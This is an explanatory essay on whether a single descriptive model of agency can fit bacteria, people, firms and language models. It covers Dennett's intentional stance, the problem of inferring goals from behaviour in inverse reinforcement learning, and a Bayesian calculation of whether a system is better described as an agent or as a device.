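# Can one descriptive model of agency fit many kinds of agents?

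## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

An agent, broadly defined, is a system that an observer can describe as using information to pursue goals. Biologists apply the word to bacteria, psychologists to rats and people, economists to shoppers and firms, and computer scientists to language models and the software built on them. Each field has its own models of what its agents do. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that studies the general theory of agents, are among those who ask whether a single model could fit all these agents.

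In the comments under his post *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, Matt MacDermott (2023) asked DragonGod, another user of the forum LessWrong, "Do you expect useful generic descriptive models of agency to exist?" DragonGod said yes, and expected such models to help more than theories of ideal agents in designing systems that work in the real world. But DragonGod added that agents are not the only intelligent systems that matter, and that foundation models (large neural networks trained on broad data, including language models) are not well described as agents.

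That reservation touches an older dispute over what a system must have to count as an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, the standard view in philosophy is that an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and the usual theory explains intentional action by the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause it. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) uses a similarly demanding notion, on which an agent models the world, compares the consequences of its options and selects the one that best advances its goals. Other writers use definitions that a bacterium can meet. The encyclopedia entry describes a notion of "minimal agency" that requires only that a system regulate its exchanges with its surroundings and maintain its own metabolism. This less demanding notion still excludes every existing robot and computer program, since none of them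 has a metabolism. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, find no consensus on the threshold for agency, but they warn against having no threshold at all. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, so a definition that requires only a preferred state would count all four as agents.

The broad definition is still the better starting point, because a narrow one would decide in advance something that should be tested. If only systems that compare consequences count as agents, then every agent has some internal model of its surroundings by definition, and no experiment on rats could show otherwise.

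### Descriptive, as opposed to normative

A normative model describes how an ideal agent would behave, and people judge it by the principles behind it. A descriptive model describes how existing agents behave or work inside, and people judge it by its fit and its predictions. MacDermott's main example of normative work is the *Embedded Agency* essays, which he sums up as a search for an embedded AIXI. AIXI is a mathematically ideal agent that can consider every possible model of its world and every consequence of its actions, which no computer could do. An embedded version would have to live inside the world it reasons about, with limited memory and computing power. He classifies work as descriptive if it aims to understand the agents people actually encounter. One example is shard theory, an attempt to understand how goals form during the training of a neural network.

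Economics has had the same division for decades. Expected utility theory holds that an agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, weights the numbers by probability and takes the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that the theory still has wide support as a norm, but that researchers no longer generally take it to describe how people choose. The classic counterexample comes from the economist Maurice Allais. People first choose between 1 million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of 5 million in the second.

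No assignment of utilities permits both choices. Writing $u$ for utility and amounts in millions, a preference for the certain million implies

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and the same inequality requires the 11% chance in the second pair. Slovic and Tversky found the forbidden pattern in 17 of 29 subjects in 1974. Whether those 17 people made a mistake is a question for normative theory. Anyone who wants to predict them needs a different model either way.

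MacDermott argues that the descriptive problem is a different task from the normative one, not a harder version of it. He compares building a perfect chess program with summarising how an arbitrary program plays, which someone could attempt without even knowing the rules. He was replying to a commenter on his post who had linked to a paper arguing that the descriptive problem is harder, because a builder has to understand only one agent while a forecaster has to understand all of them.

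MacDermott split the descriptive task into five subproblems:

- *Input and output channels.* A physical description of the world contains no actions or observations, so the modeller has to define them and decide where the agent ends. With a firm, for instance, it is not obvious whether a contractor falls inside or outside.
- *Internal components.* Agents presumably contain goals and some model of the world. What else do they contain, and how do the parts work mathematically?
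- *Future agents.* How does an agent relate to its later self or to its successors, and how far do goals pass down the line?
- *Subagents and superagents.* Do agents contain smaller agents, when does a group amount to a larger one, and how do the goals at the two levels relate?
- *Identifying agents.* Can anyone determine which parts of the world contain agents and read off their components? Should the resulting models be as accurate as those of physics, or only a rough guide, as in economics?

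The other four correspond loosely to problems in *Embedded Agency*, but identifying agents has no normative counterpart, because someone who specifies an ideal agent already knows where it is and what it wants.

### The working vocabulary

A policy is a rule that specifies what a system does after every possible history of inputs. For a simple thermostat, "run the boiler whenever the latest reading is below 20 degrees" is a complete policy. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that an observer describes an agent as maximising, such as 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss in chess. When the numbers score single steps instead of outcomes, researchers call it a reward function. A world model is internal information that a system can use to work out the consequences of actions, like the map of a room that some robot vacuum cleaners learn as they move around.

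The cautious version of descriptive utility theory is only that people choose *as if* they assigned numerical utilities to outcomes, so a utility function need not exist inside the agent. The bolder version is that people really have degrees of belief and desire, and that these determine their choices.

Philosophers have a parallel set of terms for ways of predicting a system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished three "stances":

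- From the physical stance, one predicts from a thing's physical state and the laws of nature: when the snow comes, that branch will break.
- From the design stance, one assumes that a thing will work as its design intends: the alarm clock will ring at the hour on its dial, whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
- From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational holder of beliefs and desires: a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go for the cheese.

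We can take any of the three stances toward a chess computer. Taking the physical stance means tracing electrical energy through its circuits, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. Taking the design stance means following its program, but Dennett noted that by 1971 the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent's best hope is to take the intentional stance and ask what the most rational move would be. Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic. The intentional stance suits someone playing against the machine, the design stance someone redesigning it, and the physical stance someone repairing it.

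In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett turned the intentional stance into a procedure. The predictor treats the system as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. The predictor assumes perfect rationality at first and revises downward as the evidence demands, so the most widely used descriptive method is built on a normative model of what an agent ought to believe and want. Later researchers have developed formal, testable versions of the stance.

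### How generic?

People who hope for a general account of agency want at least three different things, and success at one is no evidence of success at the others.

The least demanding answer is a shared vocabulary. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. An agent's profile is the degree to which it has each capacity, and agents with similar profiles may form a type. A sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a place on the reef to settle but cannot plan, scores low overall, and so does a vacuum cleaner that maps its room. The vocabulary lets a biologist and an engineer describe both in the same terms, but it does not predict where the larva will settle.

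More ambitious is a shared model form: one set of equations for many agents, with only the parameters refitted. That is what "generic model" means in the strict sense, and its rival is the agent-specific model, whose form someone has built for one species, person, organisation or machine. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, gives a simple case. To predict the sure sum that a person would accept in place of a gamble paying $z_i$ with probability $p_i$, take

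$$f_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i z_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

and fit the single number $\alpha$ to the person's choices. For an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, $\alpha = 1$ gives 50 dollars, the average payout, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 25, the answer of a cautious person. Nothing in the equation mentions people. With seeds in place of dollars, someone could fit it to a pigeon.

The third ambition is a theory for inferring a system's goals and beliefs from its physical description. MacDermott's version would start from the weights of a neural network, or from a cellular model of a squirrel, and identify what goals and world model the system has, if any. A shared model form could be very successful without bringing such a theory any nearer, because an equation may fit the squirrel's behaviour while matching nothing in its cells. People disagree about whether there is a unified theory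 of this kind to find.

### How useful?

A model can be generic and descriptive and still be worthless, so "useful" needs a standard. Four tests supply one.

A useful model rules something out. Dennett gives an example of a description that does not. One can treat the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but everyone already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. Liang's equation, by contrast, rules out a good deal, including people who misjudge probabilities or whose attitude to risk differs between gains and losses. Economists can now measure how much a model rules out, which they call its restrictiveness.

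A useful model also predicts behaviour that its makers did not use in fitting it. Raw accuracy is a poor measure here, because some behaviour is noisy and no model could predict it well from the information at hand. Liang describes a score by Fudenberg and colleagues, completeness, that allows for this:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of a naive guess} - \text{error of the model}}{\text{error of a naive guess} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

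If a naive guess is off by 10 on average, the best possible predictor by 2 and the model by 8, the model has achieved a quarter of the possible improvement over the naive guess. A low fraction means that the model is missing patterns in the data, while a high fraction alongside large errors means that better predictions will require measuring something new. How specific the prediction is also matters. Dennett observed that we cannot use the intentional stance to predict a particular stock trader's exact orders, but we can use it to predict with great confidence that the trader will not buy utilities today.

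Another criterion is transfer, which means success on situations or agents to which nobody fitted the model. It can favour models that are less accurate in the domain where they were fitted. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compares economic models with two black-box learning algorithms at predicting people's attitudes to simple gambles, and the economic models transfer more reliably from one domain to another. Transfer is the central test for a question about generic models, but moving from one set of human gamblers to another is a small step compared with moving from a gambler to a bacterium.

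Last, a generic model should need less data, computation or labour than an agent-specific model of equal accuracy. Dennett imagines a prediction contest between an ordinary person and a Martian who predicts human affairs by tracking particles. They overhear a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. Both predict that a car will stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The person needs only the call to predict this, while the Martian has to compute every braking and turn along the route. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a reason for this difference. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and no single chemical or physiological mechanism covers just those cases, but "It wants food and does what it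 thinks will get it" does.

A model has to be judged on all four tests together, because a single test can be easy to pass. For example, a table that lists the average response to every situation already observed will predict responses in those situations as well as any model can, but it rules out no pattern of behaviour and gives no prediction for a new situation.

### Five cases

The intentional description of a thermostat does rule out some behavior. If the device "wants" 20 degrees and "believes" that the room is at 18, the boiler should come on, and it nearly always does. But the wiring diagram gives the same prediction with no more effort, and the same mechanism causes every switch. The description also transfers too easily. Dennett points out that the same control mechanism, attached to a water tank or a train, will regulate the water or the speed, which suggests that its "beliefs"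 about heat had little content.

A description in terms of beliefs and desires works better for a rat. Most people could predict what Dennett's mouse would do without knowing anything about its training, and they would be astonished to see it walk to the cat. It is less clear whether the beliefs and desires that explain a rat's behavior in one maze would predict its behavior in the next better than a model of that animal's particular habits.

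Expected utility theory makes predictions about a shopper that could turn out to be false, and some people's choices in Allais's gambles do contradict it. Theorists have responded with looser models. Cumulative prospect theory, for example, allows for people misperceiving probabilities and treating losses differently from gains, and it predicts better from the same inputs. Each time theorists loosen the model, they have to ask again how much it still rules out.

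A firm can be modelled as one agent or as many. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group may be both made up of agents and an agent itself, though philosophers still disagree about whether a group's agency reduces to that of its members. Modelling the firm as one agent avoids modelling every employee, but the model may become inaccurate when departments have different goals.

Opinion is most divided on language models. DragonGod is doubtful, but *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance explains these systems better than the design or physical stance does, whereas it adds nothing to our understanding of a hammer. The essay's main reason is that the systems' output is in practice indistinguishable from human conversation. That is a reason to try the stance, but a system could talk like a person and still act in new situations in ways that no stable set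 of beliefs and desires predicts. The same network can also run under different instructions and with different tools, so a modeller has to choose whether the agent is the network alone or the network together with its instructions and tools.

### Who needs the answer

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, have the most immediate use for a good descriptive model. According to MacDermott, the ambitious hope is to inspect a trained system, check whether its goals are acceptable and perhaps edit them directly. A more modest hope is to understand how goals form well enough to steer the process during training. Both require a model that transfers to new settings and systems, because a description fitted to one system in the laboratory gives little assurance about that system in use, and less about its successor. Descriptive work might also settle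 more basic questions, such as whether intelligent systems must be agents at all.

Scientists who compare species need a model that applies to all of them. Liang remarks that a model that predicts imperfectly across many domains can be more useful than one that is highly accurate in a single domain, because it lets evidence from one setting inform decisions in another. A researcher who fits $\alpha$ to pigeons and to people can say which of them is more averse to risk only if the same equation describes both, because otherwise the two numbers do not measure the same thing.

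## Can behaviour alone show what a system believes and wants?

Dennett's recipe for the intentional stance works forward, from a system's beliefs and desires to what it will do. Someone who studies an unfamiliar organism or a newly trained network usually has to work backward, from what the system does to what it believes and wants. The trouble with working backward is that it is too easy. Take any policy $\pi$ and write down a reward function that pays 1 when the system does what the policy prescribes and 0 when it does anything else:

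$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is an action and $\pi(s)$ is the action that the policy prescribes. The system collects the largest possible reward at every step, so it is a perfect maximiser of $R_\pi$. This is true of a chess champion, a pigeon and a stone, whose policy is to lie where it is. Dennett's lectern is a special case of this construction. Nobody can use $R_\pi$ to predict anything, because one must already know the policy to write it down, and a system that behaved differently would be assigned a different reward function.

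So "this system maximises a utility function" becomes a hypothesis only when the theorist restricts what the utility may depend on. Liang's equation does this by allowing only sums of money and a single parameter. One might still suspect that $R_\pi$ is a mere trick that a proper theory of beliefs and goals would exclude.

### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) built such a theory in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine a theorist studying a system, such as a robot someone else designed for an unknown purpose. The theorist wants to find every consistent way of treating the system as an agent.

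They describe the system as a *transducer*. At each step, a transducer gives an output drawn from some probability distribution, receives an input, and becomes a new transducer with a new distribution for its next output. For a thermostat, the output is "boiler on" or "boiler off" and the input is a temperature reading. The description covers only outward behaviour, so two devices that work differently inside but respond identically count as the same transducer. The theorist knows all of this behaviour, including what the system would do after sequences of inputs that never arrive.

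The theorist then invents a *teleo-environment* for the system. This is a second transducer that takes the system's actions as inputs and returns sensor readings. At each step it also signals success or no success, but the system cannot observe this signal. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy gives a higher probability of at least one success.

If the system's policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, the theorist may attribute that teleo-environment to the system as its beliefs and goal. The system behaves just as an ideally rational agent would if it believed it was in that environment and wanted that kind of success. This attribution doesn't depend on the system's real environment, so the theorist could describe a thermostat on a laboratory bench as an agent that believes it is heating a house.

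Every system has at least one interpretation under which its policy is optimal. If success is impossible whatever the system does, all policies tie at zero, so all are optimal. That interpretation is useless. To try to single out real agents, we might require that the system's policy be the *only* optimal one, so that the attributed beliefs and goal completely determine its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, whose outputs involve no chance.

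One half of the proof treats a policy that involves chance as a mixture of deterministic policies, so its probability of success is the average of theirs. If that average equals the maximum, every policy in the mixture must reach the maximum too, so the random policy is never the only one that does. The other half takes any deterministic policy and constructs an environment in which a single departure from it makes later success impossible. For example, success might have an even chance of occurring at each step as long as the system has never departed from the policy. A system that always keeps to the policy will eventually succeed with probability 1. One that departs at the third step has had only two chances, so its probability of success is $1 - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{4}$. Any deterministic system therefore passes this test, whether it is a music box or a chess program.

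McGregor and colleagues call the result a kind of "no-go theorem" for detecting agents by some special feature of their behaviour. Researchers who compare how well agent and device descriptions predict a system avoid this result only because they start with a restricted list of each. The theorem covers only which attributions are permissible, not which are useful. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework cannot rank attributions, and they doubt that anyone will ever explain a real agent well by supposing it believes that it must act exactly as it does.

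McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) suspect that the answer lies in limited rationality, and a result in their *Formalising the intentional stance 2* gives this some support. It concerns policies that are optimal only among those a limited agent could follow. In a simple version of their example, the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver needs the second exit from a motorway but cannot remember, on reaching an exit, whether it is the first or the second. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he always drives on, he misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gets him home a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do. So a random policy can be uniquely optimal given an agent's limits, though not given its beliefs and goals alone, but the theorist has to supply those limits.

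### Beliefs that depend on goals

Attributed beliefs also have to change as the system receives new inputs. The standard account of rational change is Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in the light of evidence. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any exchange of actions and sensor readings, the remaining policy is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update, which they call *value-laden filtering*, applies Bayes' rule to both the sensor readings and the assumption that success has not yet occurred, even if it has.

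For example, an agent might want to succeed at least once. At the first step it either succeeds and enters environment X, with probability 0.9, or fails and enters environment Y. Its sensors cannot distinguish the two. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The best policy is to choose B and ignore X, even though ordinary Bayesian reasoning gives X a 90% probability. The agent has already succeeded if it is in X, so choosing A leaves its total probability of at least one success at 0.9, while choosing B raises it to 1.

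A theorist who saw only the second step would find an agent that acts as if it were certain of being in Y. The theorist could also describe the same agent by rewriting the environment so that success can occur only once. The attributed beliefs then follow Bayes' rule in the ordinary way, and the agent correctly believes that it is probably in X but has nothing left to gain there. This change only moves part of the explanation from the agent's beliefs to its goal. The agent behaves identically under both descriptions, so no observation of its behaviour could show which is right.

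### Looking inside

Many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so an obvious next step is to examine the mechanism. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose a stricter test that does this. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent's actions earn rewards and affect a state that the agent never sees, though it receives signals that carry imperfect information about that state.

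The system to be interpreted is a machine. Each input moves it from one internal state to another, and its output depends only on its current internal state. The theorist proposes a decision problem and assigns every internal state a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the problem's hidden states. The interpretation passes if it meets two conditions. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. And in every internal state, the machine's output must be the best action for an agent with the assigned belief.

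Biehl and Virgo illustrate the test with a machine whose internal state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1. The machine outputs 1 when $m$ is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. The proposed dictionary reads $m$ as the probability that a hidden state is 1 and not 2. When $m = 0$ the machine outputs 1, and if the next input is 1, its internal rule moves it to $m = 0.25$. In the proposed decision problem, action 1 in hidden state 2 leads to either hidden state with equal probability. Signal 1 then has a probability of 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, so Bayes' rule gives

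$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.25,$$

which is where the machine went. The match holds for all the other internal states and inputs too. A machine that moved to 0.4 instead would have given the same next output, but this interpretation of it would have been false.

The test therefore rejects some interpretations that fit the outputs. It is strict in requiring exact Bayesian updating, which excludes any animal or machine that reasons approximately. But it requires only that beliefs be consistent, not correct, and the hidden state need not exist, so a version of the original trick still works. For any deterministic machine, the theorist can let the "hidden state" be an imaginary copy of the machine's own internal state and set the reward to 1 for whatever the machine outputs in that state. The beliefs then update perfectly and every output is optimal. Looking inside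 the machine gives the theorist more evidence, but the theorist still has to say which decision problems are worth considering.

### Separating goals from errors

So far the theorist has assumed that the agent acts optimally, at least within its limits, and has been free to invent its environment. Most practical work instead treats the environment as known. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour in that known environment. They usually assume that the agent acts optimally, perhaps with some random noise. But people make systematic errors, and researchers who ignore these errors will mistake them for preferences.

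In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens if the observer has to infer the errors too. They represent a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward function and $p$ is a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

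Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ returns $\pi$ when given $R$. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$, so $p(R) = \pi$ for every $R$. Observing the policy therefore puts no restriction on the reward function.

Suppose that someone offered cake and salad always picks the cake. At least three accounts fit:

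| Account | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner | What would please this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the highest reward | Cake |
| Anti-rational salad-lover | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lowest reward | Salad |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Take cake, whatever the rewards | Either |

All three pairs have general versions that work for any policy $\pi$. One pairs the reward function $R_\pi$ with a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Another pairs $-R_\pi$ with an anti-greedy planner, which minimises immediate reward. The last pairs a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always returns $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate because each one merely stores the policy in either the planner or the reward function.

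Scientists often face many hypotheses that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Perhaps the anti-rational salad-lover is just a needlessly complicated idea. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply by measuring the simplicity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a measure known as Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Take the simplest compatible pair $(p, R)$, whatever it is. Applying $p$ to $R$ yields the policy $\pi$, and this takes only a short extra instruction.
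2. Given $\pi$, a few more short instructions build any of the degenerate pairs.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair there is.

A preference for simplicity cannot rule out false accounts that fit a person's behaviour. It may even favour them, because a realistic account is probably much longer. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A person's policy, meaning what they do in each situation, already determines what they pay. A realistic account must also include how much of each price reflects taste and how much reflects the irrelevant number. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that simplicity may favour false accounts as a conjecture, supported by informal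 arguments, and it is easier to dispute than the rest of their argument.

But their conclusion does not depend entirely on the conjecture. Even if the realistic account $(p, R)$ were very simple, $(-p, -R)$ would need only a few extra symbols. This account reverses the reward function and has the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward function it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and simplicity alone cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

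The obvious repairs do not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs remain among the simplest even if complexity includes a program's running time as well as its length, at least if planners can read the code of a reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above but admit others that store half of the policy in each. A better objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account is a single symbol. Their argument covers only languages in which operations such as "reverse this" and "take the maximum" are short. But choosing a language because it makes the right answer short requires already knowing the right answer.

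### When the ambiguity matters

An observer who knows the whole policy can still predict every action. Armstrong and Mindermann assume such an observer, and they point out that it would therefore learn nothing from further observation. The three accounts of the cake-eater give the same predictions for every lunch that the policy covers, so an observer who only wants to predict those lunches doesn't need to choose between them.

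Real observers never know a whole policy. They see some behaviour in some situations and need a model that also works in new ones, where the accounts can diverge. If the cake has always stood on the left, the eater might simply have a habit of taking the left-hand plate, and would take the salad if the plates were swapped. The accounts can also diverge when the agent changes. Suppose a friend persuades the cake-eater to stop and think before choosing, which makes the planner more rational. A cake-lover would still take cake, but a salad-lover who had been acting against their own interest would switch to salad. The same problem arises for any learning system that gets better at planning between observations.

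Observed behaviour can leave us as uncertain about an agent's world model as about its rewards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis to world models and examines which actions remain possible in new conditions, given this uncertainty.

The ambiguity also matters to anyone who wants to help. A caterer trying to please the cake-eater should serve cake if one account is right and salad if the other is, and predicting past lunches perfectly does not show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever a helper does, the result may be much worse than the best possible one. Some reward function fits everything observed and makes the helper's shortfall at least half the largest shortfall anyone could have under any reward function.

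Because of this difference between prediction and help, success at imitation is also weak evidence that an inverse reinforcement learning method has found anyone's goals. Engineers often use these methods for imitation, so that a robot can learn a task from a demonstration. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), for example, treats a demonstrator as a planner with limited rationality and infers the intention behind a few demonstrations in the form of a short program. If the robot does the job, it does not matter for imitation whether the program matches what the demonstrator really wanted.

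### What can narrow the answer down

People routinely attribute preferences to each other, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which choices count as mistakes. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. A modest set might be enough, with data filling in the rest, but which assumptions it should include is an open problem.

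A system's internal structure might help show what it believes and wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and chooses to call Bob rather than fold. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have inferred from his confident manner that his hand is better. These goals are opposites here, yet they lead to the same action. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half. Either discovery would seem to reveal what she believes and wants, provided that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. Variables in a brain or a neural network have no labels,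 so we would still have to work out what they represent.

The more common approach is to assume a planner. A popular choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, on which better actions are more likely but mistakes occur:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how reliably it picks the better option. If cake is worth 1 more than salad and $\beta = 1$, the agent picks cake about 73% of the time. This assumption excludes the anti-rational salad-lover. It also gives the wrong preferences for anyone whose mistakes are systematic. For example, a person who wants to eat salad but gives in to cake every day will appear to strongly prefer cake.

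Even if we know the correct planner, behaviour leaves some ambiguity about the reward. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ doesn't change which policies are best, where $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a number and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step into the future. This change, called potential shaping, is like giving a bonus for arriving in a state and taking it back on departure. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a family of planners closely related to the Boltzmann kind, that behaviour identifies rewards only up to potential shaping and changes to the rewards for events that never occur.

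Economists face the same problem when they model people's decisions over time. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy alone does not determine the agent's discount factor, rewards and beliefs, but it can reveal a good deal about one of them when the others are known. For example, if a player who is serving wants only to win the game, the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and an economist can estimate the player's beliefs from their choices.

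Better psychology can improve the assumptions about the planner, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be perfect. This would hardly matter if small errors in the planner caused only small errors in the inferred reward.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) first examines errors in the assumed form of the planner. A method that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification. The Boltzmann assumption is much more robust. As long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, the inferred reward function will have the same optimal policies as the true one, even if the agent's mistakes do not follow the Boltzmann formula. An incorrect value of $\beta$ does not change these optimal policies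 either.

An incorrect discount factor or account of how actions change the world removes the guarantee for all the standard planners. Skalse and Abate also found that no standard planner can guarantee transfer to an environment with different dynamics or a different discount factor, even when the assumptions about the original environment are exactly right. They presumed at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a similar reward function.

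Behaviour alone does not always show what a system believes and wants. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that an error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 means that the two rank all policies in the same order. They describe this distance as very large. It can arise through potential shaping. Adding $0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward does not change the behaviour of an agent with a discount factor of 0.99. For an agent with a factor of 0.98, the same addition equals a shaping term that does not affect behaviour plus an extra reward of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$, which can. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state, reaching that state earns an extra reward of 10, which may exceed everything in the original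 reward function.

Small errors in the observed policy can be equally misleading. Two agents with very weak but opposite preferences both act almost at random, so an observer who estimates a policy from a limited sample may mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that mistakes about which options the agent had can be catastrophic in some cases. For example, an observer who doesn't know that a canteen has run out of salad may wrongly conclude that someone who takes cake prefers it to salad.

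These worst-case theorems show that some reward functions lead to large errors, but not how often such reward functions occur. Real goals may lead to smaller errors than the ones in the proofs. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions could avoid some of the problems, and that other kinds of data could supplement behaviour. The restriction works only if the true reward function is still among the candidates, and an observer cannot know that from the agent's behaviour alone.

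## When does treating a system as an agent improve prediction?

If a theorist restricts the goals a system might have, a description without goals may predict the system better, and the claim that it is an agent can then fail. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by a goal from which they work out the outputs. An observer can describe any system either way, so the result is a probability that the system is an agent, given the observer's background knowledge.

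The following examples come from Dennett. Someone who says that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" still has to explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because its switching rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. The agent description is much simpler for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A mechanical description of its policy network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. The policy network can play well without searching ahead, so the agent description can be the better one even for a system that only reacts to the current board position.

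An observer usually doesn't know which rule a device might follow, so Orseau and colleagues average over many. They give each candidate device $d$ a weight $w_d$, and the probability of the outputs $y$ given the inputs $x$ is

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x)$$

They build a similar average, $M_g$, over goals. For each goal they compute the best action in every state, and they assume that the agent takes it except for some fraction of errors $\varepsilon$, which they also average over. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

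$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Each average is a product of step-by-step predictions, and each prediction uses only the earlier steps. So a description can't do well just by fitting the behaviour afterwards.

### Eight identical moves

Suppose a system has four possible moves and makes the same one eight times in a row. The modeller lists four equally weighted goals, each with a single best move at every step, and the device description treats all eight steps as the same situation. For a device, the formula gives

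$$M_d = \frac{3!\,8!}{11!} = \frac{1}{165} \approx 0.0061$$

An observer would get this by giving the first move a probability of 1/4, its first repetition 2/5, the next 3/6, and so on up to 8/11 as the habit becomes clearer.

For an agent whose every move is best for its goal, averaging over error rates gives $\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^8\, d\varepsilon = 1/9$. If every move is wrong for a goal, the errors could have gone to any of three wrong moves each time, so the result is $(1/3)^8 \times 1/9 = 1/59{,}049$. When the moves suit one goal and are wrong for the other three,

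$$M_g = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{9} + \frac{3}{59{,}049}\right) \approx 0.0278, \qquad P(\text{agent}) = \frac{0.0278}{0.0278 + 0.0061} \approx 0.82$$

When they are wrong for all four goals, $M_g$ is just $1/59{,}049$, or about 0.000017, and

$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{0.000017}{0.000017 + 0.0061} \approx 0.003$$

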